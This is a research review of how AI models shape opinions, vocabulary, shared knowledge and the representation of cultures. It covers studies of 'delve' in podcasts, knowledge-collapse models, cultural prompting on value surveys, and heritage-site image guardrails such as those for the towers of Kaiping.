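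The closest experiment on historical beliefs tested the effects of reading. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans Wikipedia or GPT-4o summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and a 1968 student campaign for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

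Readers of GPT-4o's ordinary summaries averaged 3.57, and readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47. The average was 3.67 when the researchers deliberately gave the model a liberal perspective and 3.36 when they gave it a conservative one. All the summaries were factually accurate, so framing and emphasis were apparently enough to change opinions.

The effect of the ordinary summaries is small and uncertain. If the four groups were equal in size, the difference of 0.10 is only about 2.2 times its standard error. Shu and colleagues also found no statistically significant effect of these summaries when they examined liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect in each group. Wikipedia is not a neutral standard, so the experiment compares two accounts without showing which is more slanted. Participants' views on whether strikes are appropriate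 are still political opinions, even though they gave them after reading about history.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) come closer to studying culture by measuring personal values. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to help them think without recommending a decision. The others read fixed considerations from the same three models. A questionnaire then measured how much weight participants gave to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to their relations with others.

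People who talked to a model moved toward personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than those who only read the text. Interaction also had more effect than fixed text in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' first experiment, but this time there was no deliberate bias. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI.

The direction of the shift resembles the individualist advice that Jeripity Venkata found models giving to users in several countries. But all of Rahman and colleagues' participants were American, and none discussed the dilemma with another person. Talking through a problem with anyone might draw attention to personal interests, so the result doesn't show that models pull people toward Western values.

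No published experiment seems to have tested whether ordinary autocomplete changes what writers believe about a culture. Researchers could test this by adapting Agarwal and colleagues' design. They could first ask Indians and Americans how important worship, food and family visits are to Diwali. Several weeks later, participants would write about the festival without autocomplete, with ordinary autocomplete, or with autocomplete designed for India. They would answer the same questions again that day and a month later. Americans who have never celebrated Diwali would have no memories of their own to check the suggestions against, so their beliefs might change more than those of Indians who celebrate it every year.

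## Whether model language spreads into shared speech and knowledge

Someone who accepts a suggested phrase in one essay may never use it again. A model changes a shared language only if people use its characteristic wording when they speak without it. Written text is poor evidence of this, because the writer may have pasted the words from a chatbot. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024, revised 2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, therefore looked for words characteristic of ChatGPT in unscripted podcast conversations.

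### "Delve" in podcasts

To identify those words, the researchers had GPT models polish or rephrase human texts, including abstracts, emails and student essays, then compared how often each word occurred before and after. "Delve" ranked at or near the top for the early models. "Showcase", "intricacies" and "meticulous" also ranked high.

The podcasts date from January 2017 to April 2026. To exclude monologues, the researchers required at least two speakers and four exchanges in a ten-minute slice of each episode. They then used a program trained on human ratings to detect spontaneous speech from the audio. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of conversation.

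Words become more or less common for many reasons, so a simple comparison of "delve" before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could mislead. Yakura and colleagues used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparison words that estimates what would have happened without ChatGPT. The comparison words are ones that the GPT models neither favoured nor avoided. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the shares of episodes containing each comparison word in a given month, the estimate for "delve" is

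estimate = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The weights w are never negative and add up to 1. The researchers chose them so that the mix followed "delve" as closely as possible before the release, then kept them fixed. Suppose that two comparison words occurred in 2 and 6 per cent of episodes, and "delve" in 3 per cent. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 reproduce that 3 per cent. If the two words later rise to 2.4 and 6.8 per cent, the same weights give 3.5 per cent, so "delve" at 5.04 per cent would be 44 per cent above the estimate. (Real weights have to fit many months at once.)

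In science and technology podcasts, the rise was indeed 44 per cent, but it did not last:

| Podcasts | "Delve" 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | "Delve" in the last six months of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

The evidence for a rise in "delve" is strong only in science and technology, where the margin of error runs from 22 to 63 per cent. In sports podcasts, the word was slightly less common than expected. But the result does not depend on "delve" alone. Of the 36 words that the GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common than expected, 13 of them clearly so, and only two clearly declined. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than expected after "delve" had fallen back.

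Tom Juzek, a linguist whose students found a similar pattern in podcasts, warns in the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* that natural language change could also explain such increases. Yakura and colleagues tested this by treating each of 28 earlier months as ChatGPT's release date, and found no comparable rise after any of them. Natural change therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But the data don't show which speakers used ChatGPT, and some may have picked up "delve" from articles or colleagues.

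### What the experiment adds

Yakura and colleagues ran a randomised experiment to test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's choice of words. They had 496 native English speakers play a game in which they identified pictures from a chatbot's descriptions. For each pair of synonyms, such as "cup" and "mug", the chatbot used one word, chosen at random. The participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles before describing nine new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present.

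In these descriptions, participants used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and its synonym 23 per cent. When asked which word they preferred, they chose the chatbot's 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

Earlier research found that people copy each other's words in conversation to about the same extent, so the experiment suggests that a chatbot influences speech much as a human partner does. But the same few chatbots talk to hundreds of millions of people. Adopting "mug" briefly is a much smaller change than adopting "delve" for a year, and the experiment can't show how long the influence lasts because it measured speech only minutes after the game.

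People can also change their vocabulary without changing what they know about a culture. A podcast host who says "delve into Diwali" may know as much about the worship of Lakshmi as one who says "look at Diwali", and a family could forget a ritual without picking up any words from a chatbot. In the podcast study, the words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech, so the study doesn't show that people lost vocabulary. It does show that a model's habits can reach people's unassisted speech, so other habits plausibly could too, such as which facts about a festival the model mentions first.

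### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

The fear of knowledge collapse, which led Wright and colleagues to measure the variety of claims in model answers, concerns those facts. Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024, published in *AI and Society* in 2025) shows mathematically how it could happen even if no answer is false. The Decoder quotes one of Peterson's examples, in which someone asks what causes inflation and a model answers "monetary policy". The answer is defensible but leaves out economists' other explanations.

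The model represents everything there is to know as a bell curve with slightly thick tails. Common knowledge is in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. The simulation then works as follows:

1. Each learner chooses between a costly source that covers the whole curve and a cheaper AI source that covers only the middle. In one setting, the cheap source reaches 0.75 standard deviations on either side of the mean, which is a little over half of the curve.
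2. What the learners find is combined into a second curve, the public's picture of the world.
3. A learner's reward is the amount by which the new finding brings the public curve closer to the true one. Learners estimate from past rewards which source is worth its price.
4. In some versions, a new generation regularly replaces the old one and takes the knowledge it inherits for everything there is.

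Peterson measures the gap between the two curves with the Hellinger distance. For a list of possibilities with true shares p and public shares q, it is

H = √(1 − Σ √(pq))

The distance is 0 when the shares match and 1 when they have nothing in common. Suppose that 70 per cent of families would mention lamps first when describing a festival, and that three rarer customs would each come first for 10 per cent. If nine published accounts all describe lamps, the distance is √(1 − √0.7), or 0.40. A tenth account that describes one of the rarer customs reduces it to 0.33 and earns its author about 0.08, whereas another account of lamps, even an accurate one, earns nothing because it leaves the distance unchanged.

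Peterson reports that in the default version of the simulation, making the AI source 20 per cent cheaper left public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as they were without a discount. *The Danger of AI-Generated Information*, which republishes the results section, reports that without generational change the public curve is too narrow but stable, so it doesn't collapse in the strict sense of getting steadily worse. With generational change, public beliefs end up much further from the truth, and it makes little difference whether a new generation arrives every three rounds or every 20.

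The figure of 2.3 depends on the model's assumptions, so it is not a forecast. The most important assumption is that the AI source can't reach the tails at all. Real language models can produce many rare facts when asked, and their answers have become more varied since 2022. A chatbot may also bring rare knowledge to people who would never otherwise have reached it, such as a student far from a good library. On the other hand, learners in Peterson's model gain by finding what others have missed. Most people who ask a chatbot about a festival want a quick answer and get no such reward, so they have less reason to look further.

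Shared knowledge could shrink even if AI gave perfectly good answers. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, in which people who solve problems themselves also add to the general knowledge that others rely on. In the model, when AI agents solve the problems for them, people learn less and this general knowledge gradually declines. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) finds partial support for this idea, most directly in activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. But it finds no evidence of society-wide collapse, and notes that people might spend the time they save on harder problems and share those results instead.

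### Several models instead of one

The AI source in Peterson's simulation is narrow from the start. Real models could also become narrower over time, because developers train new ones on web text that older ones partly generated. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse, and rare material usually disappears first. Detecting and removing AI-written pages would not fully prevent it. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a journalist who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article unaided. A detector would not flag the article, even though it repeats the model's choices. Journalists who all consult Google's top results can cause similar repetition, but AI makes it much easier to produce.

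Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a group of different models withstands this loop better than a single model. They trained identical copies of a small model on separate, equal slices of Wikipedia text. Groups had one, two, four or 16 models, and each group had the same total amount of text. The trained models then wrote continuations of Wikipedia passages. The researchers pooled and shuffled these and divided them among the models in the group as training text for the next round.

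The models were scored after each of ten rounds by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts genuine text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. The single model did best at first, because it had learned from all the text, but deteriorated quickly. The 16 models, which had each learned from a sixteenth of the text, started badly and improved. Averaged over the ten rounds, the group of four had the best score. Over 20 rounds, a group of more than four did best.

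The advantage persisted when Hodel and West replaced a tenth of the generated text with original Wikipedia text in every round. It grew when they used a larger model, since single models of that size collapsed faster. But even the larger model had only 350 million parameters, and commercial models are thousands of times bigger. Perplexity on Wikipedia is also a poor measure of whether the models kept rare customs or minority accounts.

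It is also unclear which models would count as different outside the laboratory. Hodel and West in effect measured diversity by counting models, however similar they were. Commercial models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave very similar answers, so models from four companies may offer much less variety than four distinct models would. A model built by Yoruba speakers from Yoruba sources would probably add more variety than another general chatbot, though Hodel and West did not test models of that kind.

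### When everyone uses the same writing assistant

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) analyzes mathematically how repeated use of a shared model affects people's writing style. It defines linguistic monoculture as a loss of variety in words, sentence structures and other features of style across a population. The theory does not cover the loss of facts or opinions.

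Each writer has a preferred style r and feels some pressure λ, between 0 and 1, to write like the model, whose style is q. With repeated use, the writer's style settles at

p = (1 − λ)r + λq

Suppose one writer prefers to use "kindly" in 80 per cent of requests and another in 20 per cent, while the model uses it in 10 per cent. If λ is 0.5 for both, they end up using it in 45 and 15 per cent of requests. The gap between them halves from 60 points to 30 and stays there, and it would vanish only if λ were 1.

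In this theory, repeatedly retraining the model on what the two people write moves the common standard but doesn't change the gap between them. If both writers contribute equally, the model drifts to 50 per cent and the writers settle at 65 and 35, still 30 points apart. If the second writer supplies 90 per cent of the training text, the model settles at 26 per cent and the writers at 53 and 23. The first writer then ends up 27 points below her preferred usage, and the second three points above theirs. Retraining a shared model on its users' writing can therefore still favour the group that writes the most.

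According to the theory, models that adapt to each user can preserve more variety. Without such models, writers who consider only their own benefit may give up more of their style than is good for everyone. A clear, standard email benefits its sender, but part of the benefit of a distinctive style goes to readers and other writers. Thejaswi and colleagues call the loss from too much conformity the "price of monoculture", but they illustrate it only with simulations and do not estimate its size from real writing.

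The theory also assumes that a writer's preferred style never changes. If exposure changes preferences, as the choice between "cup" and "mug" suggests it can, the gap could keep shrinking.

### Greenlandic Wikipedia

In a small language, a few people with a translation program can write much of what is online. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) describes how Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied Greenlandic, took over managing the Greenlandic Wikipedia and began by deleting almost everything. People who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all the articles, many with machine translation. One article gave Canada's population as 41. Eurac Research's *Greenland* notes that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders and contained grammatical errors and meaningless words.

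Languages other than Greenlandic were affected too. Volunteers on Wikipedia in four African languages told MIT Technology Review that 40 to 60 per cent of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations.

Such pages can create a feedback loop, because developers rely on Wikipedia for training text in languages that have little else online. A model that learns bad Greenlandic from Wikipedia will produce more of it, which someone may post as a new article. There is good evidence for parts of this loop, though nobody seems to have traced all of it for Greenlandic. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) ran every non-English edition through filters designed for messy web text. The filters removed a large share of the collection, including repeated templates, text in the wrong language and many articles written by bots. Models trained on the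 remaining text mostly did as well as or better than models trained on all of it, and the lowest-quality editions gained the most.

On 12 September 2025, a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee announced that the committee had accepted a proposal to close Greenlandic Wikipedia. Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025) describes most of its articles as short or unintelligible and warns that machine-generated nonsense could misrepresent the language. Any remaining content was to move to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial editions.

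AI was only part of the problem. About 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and the decision mentions an apparently negative attitude to the project in Greenland. More speakers might have corrected or rejected the bad translations. Closing the edition stops it from adding new errors, although copies of its old pages may remain in training collections. It also leaves Greenlandic speakers with one less place to publish their own account of Greenland in their own language.

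### Why cultures may resist

Nature's *Bland new world* (2026), published on 1 September, reports researchers' worries that generative AI is making culture and thought more uniform. Liu's *AI与人* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, draws on that report and includes the case against them. Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, points to the history of globalisation, in which some broad measures of diversity, such as the number of languages, have fallen, but new cultures keep emerging on a smaller scale. Liu adds that people want to be distinctive, especially when others might mistake their words for a machine's, and that a growing number avoid phrases that sound like AI.

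The later history of "delve" supports this argument. Its use fell after the press and social media had made it known as a ChatGPT word. But OpenAI's newer models also used it less, so people were hearing it less often. That could explain a return to the old level, but it does not so easily explain why use in the general sample fell 35 per cent below that level. Some speakers were probably avoiding the word.

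But people can avoid a model's habits only if they recognise them. "Meticulous" attracted less attention than "delve" and remained unusually common. In the experiment, 97 per cent of participants noticed no pattern in the chatbot's words. A missing ritual is even harder to recognise, because a description of Diwali as a time of lights and sweets doesn't sound machine-written.

Similarly, simulations suggest that resistance depends on people noticing when copying fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes work by Collins and colleagues on Rogers' paradox, the finding that copying that takes less effort than learning firsthand can spread through a population without making it better off, because copiers depend on others to keep learning. The paradox persisted when the simulations added an AI system that learns from the population's average, but it disappeared when people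 could learn for themselves whenever copying the AI failed. People can tell when a recipe turns out badly or a program crashes, but someone who copies a bland account of a festival may never find out that anything went wrong.

Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that AI flattens knowledge but proposes that uniformity within each field could lead to new ideas between fields, because standardised knowledge is easier to combine. This seems more promising for science than for local customs. A cook could combine standard descriptions of Malabar and Hyderabad biryani into a new dish, but could not learn from them about the date chutney that both left out.

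The effects measured so far are also modest. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety in meaning. These studies compared what people produced with and without AI, so they can't show whether small losses accumulate over years or people react against them, as they seem to have done with "delve".

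Such reactions can also hurt people who had good reasons to use a model. Yakura and colleagues warn that listeners may come to associate words like "delve" with low skill or uncritical use of AI. People who learned their formal English with a chatbot's help would then face prejudice over their vocabulary instead of their grammar.

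## Instructions and rules that tell a model which culture to represent

A developer can use a model's hidden instructions to tell it to represent a culture other than its default. Users can do the same by typing a sentence such as "answer as someone from Jordan would". This method, called cultural prompting, takes almost no effort and can be used with any chatbot. Most tests of it compare a model's answers to survey questions with those of real people in the country.

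### Models on a map of the world's values

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) ran an early and much-cited test in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, which they later extended to GPT-4o and published in PNAS Nexus in 2024. The test uses ten questions from international surveys, such as whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Social scientists use a country's answers to place it on a map with two axes. One runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

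Five GPT models answered the same questions as "an average human being", which gave each model a position on the map too. The researchers measured cultural bias as the straight-line distance between a model and a country:

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The researchers then told each model that it was an average human being born and living in a particular place, and repeated this for 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell to 0.36. Naming the place improved the match for 71 per cent of places with GPT-4o and 81 per cent with GPT-4 Turbo.

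Prompting made the match worse for most of the others. GPT-4o's distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, about as far as it had been from the average country without prompting. Its distance rose from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan. GPT-4o started so close to Finland and Switzerland that nearly any change would have moved it away, but that doesn't explain increases this large. It started far enough from Taiwan that prompting could have brought it much closer.

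A good score on this map also says nothing about variety within a country, because both the prompt and the target are averages.

### Newer models and four ways to name a country

Later models show the same mixed pattern. *The American Ghost in the Machine* compared eight models' default values with those of six countries, then repeated the survey with an instruction naming each country in turn. Across the six countries combined, this cultural prompting brought seven of the models closer to people's answers. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance from those answers fell from 1,037 to 792 points, or 24 per cent. (The paper gives 31 per cent because it divides by the lower figure.) Llama 3.1 moved further from people's answers in five of the six countries.

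The results were worst for France. The models' total distance from France rose by 14 per cent when the instructions named France, and every model ended up closer to the United States than to France. GPT-5's answers were 159 points from France's and 75 from America's. The paper concludes that the United States dominates how the models represent the West. Some models may also exaggerate national differences. GPT-5's and GPT-4.1's scores varied most between countries, yet neither model was among the three closest to the real figures.

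Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether it matters how a prompt introduces the country. They asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic for Jordan and English for Kenya. One version of the prompt contained only the question, in the local language. The other three also named the country as the user's home, the home of a person the model should play, or the home of someone whose answer the model should predict.

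The researchers measured the gap between a model's answer and people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each version narrowed that gap, compared with asking in English without naming a country:

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Playing a person | Predicting a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
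| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which the three ways of naming a country did about equally well. For GPT-5.4, asking for a prediction cut the gap by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. The gains came mostly on religion, gender roles and work, and the models did worse on trust in institutions and on democracy. Gemini's figure may be less reliable because the model gave a usable answer to only 79 per cent of the prediction questions.

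Stating the user's country had the least effect of the three, although it most resembles the information a chatbot gets in an ordinary conversation. The weaker effect isn't necessarily a fault, because someone who mentions living in Egypt may want advice that fits Egyptian law or prices without wanting the chatbot to adopt the majority's view of women's work.

The gaps that remain look worse than they are. Each model gave one answer per question, while the people of a country gave many. Suppose that 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of people choose the first, second, third and fourth of four ordered options. The best single answer is the second option, and its gap is

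(0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 3 ≈ 0.27

No single answer can do better, because the people disagree with each other.

### When the model has to infer the culture

People seldom tell a chatbot where they live before asking a question. When GPT-4o is asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answers orange, as most Americans would. When the question also mentions Japan, it answers green, the usual colour there. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*.

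To measure it, they wrote or collected questions, such as which of two names is more likely "here", that had one American answer and one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. For Turkey, the explicit version was in English and began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", while the implicit version was in Turkish and gave no other clue. Across seven models, explicit questions usually got the local answer at least ten percentage points more often than implicit ones, and in one case 68 points more often. The gap was smaller in larger models. It was 22 points for the larger of two Gemma models and 35 for the smaller.

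The models can therefore often give the local answer, but only when the prompt names the place. This fits the earlier finding that models can infer a user's background without adapting to it. But a question that doesn't name a place may have no right answer, since a person writing in French could live in Dakar or Montreal. GPT-4o declined to answer 64 per cent of the questions about cities when it had no cultural context, which seems reasonable.

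The default was also less American than the pumpkin example suggests. When the only clue was that the question was in Turkish, the smaller Gemma model chose the Turkish option 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On English questions that named no country, it chose the American option 60 per cent of the time, and adding "I live in the United States" raised that to 90.

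A single local word can close most of the gap between implicit and explicit prompts. The researchers found this when they put the name of a local dish, currency, city or object before the question. Agarwal and colleagues' autocomplete behaved similarly, offering Indian suggestions once the writer had typed something Indian. Naming India in the hidden instructions would give the model that cue before the writer types anything.

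Language is still a weak cue for values. Japanese prompts made email drafts less direct, but in Wedgwood and colleagues' test, changing the language alone brought only one of the four models closer to people's answers. Language is a better cue for knowledge. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compares about 80 models on local and general questions, in English and in 13 local settings. It found that in nearly all settings the local language made local knowledge easier to reach, though the models' poorer grasp of the language usually hid this advantage. Suppose a model's score on general questions falls from 70 per cent in English to 50 per cent in a local language, while its score on questions about the local culture falls only from 60 to 52 per cent. Its weaker command of the language should have lowered the second score by 20 points too, so the local language has improved its access to local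 knowledge by about 12 points.

### Whether naming a culture brings stereotypes

Naming a country in the prompt can make a model's answers more local without making them better. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts, with and without a sentence naming the country. With the country named, the stories were more alike in all five models tested. Average cosine similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 in the smaller Gemma model and from 0.317 to 0.324 in GPT-4o, where the increase was within the margin of error. A language model acting as judge also rated the stories with a named country as more stereotyped.

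Part of the increase in similarity comes from fixing the setting. Thirty human writers who have to set a story in Turkey would also mention more of the same places and foods than thirty who can set it anywhere. The study had no stories by Turkish writers to use as a baseline, and no people from the five cultures judged the stereotypes.

The researchers also tried to make a model more local without changing the prompt. They recorded the numbers inside the smaller Gemma model as it processed questions with the sentence "I live in Turkey" and without it. The average difference between the two sets of numbers forms a steering vector, v. While the model writes, the software adds a multiple of this vector to its internal state h:

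h′ = h + αv

The steered stories were almost as varied as those written without a named country. Their average similarity across the five languages was 0.338, compared with 0.331 when no country was named and 0.372 when one was. The judge also rated them as less stereotyped than the stories with a named country. But steering was less effective at making answers local, with the steered model giving the Turkish answer 70 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent when the prompt named Turkey. A method that makes answers less local would be expected to have weaker side effects, so a fair comparison would adjust α until both methods produced equally local answers. Ordinary users of commercial chatbots can't steer a model this way, but they could combine a named country with verbalized sampling.

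Developers can also train a model to respond to cultural cues. In *CoCoA*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained four models on pairs of Western and local items, such as two foods or two names, in texts with and without these cues. They wanted the models to prefer the local item when the text implied that culture and to have no preference otherwise. The average cultural bias score fell from 43 to 24, and the preference in texts without cues stayed close to an even split, at 50.2 per cent. Choosing the right name for a character is a small part of writing about a culture, so these results don't show that the models would write less clichéd stories.

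### How far to trust the survey answers

All the tests with value surveys assume that a model's answers reflect something stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, checked this with 180 questions from international opinion surveys and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, for example listing "very important" last instead of first, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. Such changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

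Leaving out a neutral option can create a preference. An earlier study had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that the model valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. The model again favoured some countries when it had four options and none was neutral, but when they added a neutral fifth option, it chose that every time. The ranking therefore depended on which options were offered, though GPT-4o may still be biased and have learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer.

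The researchers also tested cultural prompting by instructing the models to answer as people from 15 countries and comparing their answers with the national results. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the national results as the countries' results were from each other. After a program called DSPy optimised the prompts on half of the questions, the ratio was 1.94. They conclude that people from any other country are a better guide to a nation's opinions than a prompted model.

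The second ratio is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the human figures are national averages, in which individual extremes cancel out, while a model has to pick one option. Two countries typically differ by √2 × 0.114, or 0.16. If a real person's answers differed from their national average by 0.3 on a typical question, that person would be 1.9 times as far from the average as two countries are from each other, and would do no better on this test than the models with optimised prompts. The handwritten prompts did fail, because their ratio of 6.14 is far too large to explain in this way.

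Eren and Cook (2026) likewise found in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* that prompts optimised with DSPy often beat handwritten ones. But a prompt tuned to match a survey may improve the survey score without making the model's stories or advice more faithful to the culture.

These results weaken some of the evidence on cultural prompting more than the rest. A claim that GPT-4o's values resemble Finland's depends on the exact form of ten questions. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "typical person" and "world citizen", but say that this was not a comprehensive test of wording. A comparison that changes only the country is more reliable, because a bias such as a tendency to choose the first option should affect both sides. Small gains are less certain. Most of the improvements in Wedgwood and colleagues'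 table are below 0.06, and the study used one wording per language for each version. The finding that prediction beats role-play is better supported, since it held in all 13 settings for two of the models and in 11 for a third model.

### Rules for picturing the towers of Kaiping

An instruction to be Chinese doesn't specify what that involves, and a museum may want to be much more specific. In *Gen-Diaolou*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system for the diaolou of Kaiping in southern China, fortified towers that emigrants paid for in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. The towers combine Chinese and Western architecture and are a UNESCO World Heritage Site. Visitors first learn about them from texts, a map and a chatbot that plays Huang Bixiu, who built one of the towers. The visitors then describe scenes for an image generator.

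An early prototype had no special rules, and students who tried it complained that it weakened or left out the towers' distinctive features. The researchers therefore added what they call authenticity guardrails, which work on the text of a request before it reaches the image generator:

1. The visitor picks tags from a menu, such as a viewpoint, a time of day or an architectural style, and types an idea.
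2. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, expands the idea into a detailed description, using a database about the towers.
3. It applies fixed rules. The tower's shape, proportions, windows and roofline must stay the same, the scene must be in Kaiping, and the people and cultural elements must be Chinese.
4. It treats the tags as requirements. If the typed idea conflicts with a tag, the tag wins.
5. It rewrites or removes anything in the idea that still breaks a rule.
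6. The visitor reads the finished description and can edit it, which triggers a new check. Once the visitor approves, the image generator alters a standard picture of the tower to match.

The rules are stricter for the past than for the future:

| Task | Period allowed | Request | After the guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing history | 1930s only | A futuristic glass curtain wall | Masonry with iron-grille windows |
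| Imagining risks | Present or near future | A completely demolished tower | A tower with cracks and weathering |
| Planning preservation | Any future | A science-fiction spaceship | A cultural centre in the original tower |

Commercial image generators also rewrite requests, but usually without showing the new wording. This system shows visitors the new wording, although its first version didn't explain what it had removed. In a pilot study with 18 people at a university, the system silently removed an alien attack from one participant's request. Another participant warned that people might think the AI had malfunctioned. The researchers then added a pop-up message that explains the problem and suggests alternatives.

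### What the museum study compared

The researchers tested the revised system with 26 visitors to a museum of overseas Chinese history. Half used only the learning materials and expressed their ideas in sketches and short texts. The other half used the same materials and then the image generator with its guardrails on.

Both groups learned about the same number of facts. On ten questions about concepts, the group with the generator improved by 2.15 points and the other group by 1.31. A week later, the generator group answered 8.77 of ten questions correctly, and the other group answered 7.46. The groups had separate sessions, so other differences, such as a livelier discussion in one session, could explain some of the generator group's advantage.

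The study did not isolate the benefit of the guardrails, because nobody used the finished generator without them. The gains could come from making pictures at all, from spending longer on each scene, or from reading the expanded descriptions, which one visitor called "a kind of review". In the pilot study, quiz scores rose from 7.8 to 13.9 out of 15, but there too every participant used the full system.

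Han and colleagues nevertheless write that the guardrails effectively reduced the model's inventions. Their evidence is what participants said, and most found the rules useful for scenes from the past. A direct test would need a third group with an unrestricted generator, and historians to score the restricted and unrestricted images without knowing which is which.

### Stories planned as a list of questions

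Guardrails correct whatever the visitor imagines. *Competency Questions as Executable Plans* (Barla and de Berardinis, 2026) instead lets a model write only from an approved database. Its subject is Live Aid, the 1985 charity concert in London and Philadelphia to raise money for famine relief in Ethiopia.

The researchers first worked with the British Music Experience, a museum in Liverpool, to define two typical visitors: Emma, who knows nothing about the concert, and Luca, a music enthusiast. They then listed what each would want to know. Emma's questions cover topics such as the concert's date, venues and purpose, while Luca's include the order of the performances and how the broadcasters coordinated the two sites. Knowledge engineers normally use such a list to check that a database is complete, but the researchers also use it as the plot.

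To tell a story, a planner puts suitable questions in order, and a retriever looks up each answer in a database of about 20,000 short statements, such as which band played at which stadium. A language model then turns the answers into prose and must not add anything. Staff can trace a doubtful sentence back to its entry in the database, which they can't do with a chatbot's ordinary answer.

The researchers compared three kinds of retrieval. Looking up individual facts was the most precise, adding short, checked summaries of articles gave richer context, and retrieving a cluster of linked facts made the story more coherent. As with other uses of retrieval, the result can be only as varied as the sources. Most of the facts come from the open databases MusicBrainz and Wikidata, and the summaries draw on outlets such as the BBC and CNN. A visitor who wondered how Ethiopians saw the concert would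 get an answer only if someone had put that question on the list and found a source for it.

### Who writes the rules

Heritage researchers call official institutions' account of a site the "authorised heritage discourse". *I Recall the Past* (He, Su and colleagues, 2025) points out that visitors usually encounter this account, while the memories of local people remain invisible. A guardrail can make that imbalance worse because, besides leaving out the other accounts, it corrects anyone who offers one.

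The Kaiping rules show how this could happen. Before designing them, the researchers interviewed a heritage scholar and a museum director and held workshops with 12 university students. Local residents tested the finished system, but the study doesn't describe them helping to write its rules. Some rules, such as keeping the roofline, are easy to defend, but others involve a judgement about history. The menu of styles includes Baroque and Byzantine, so the buildings keep their mixed character. But every person in the picture must be Chinese, and the system replaces motifs it classifies as culturally inappropriate with Chinese ones, which is odd for towers that exist because of emigration.

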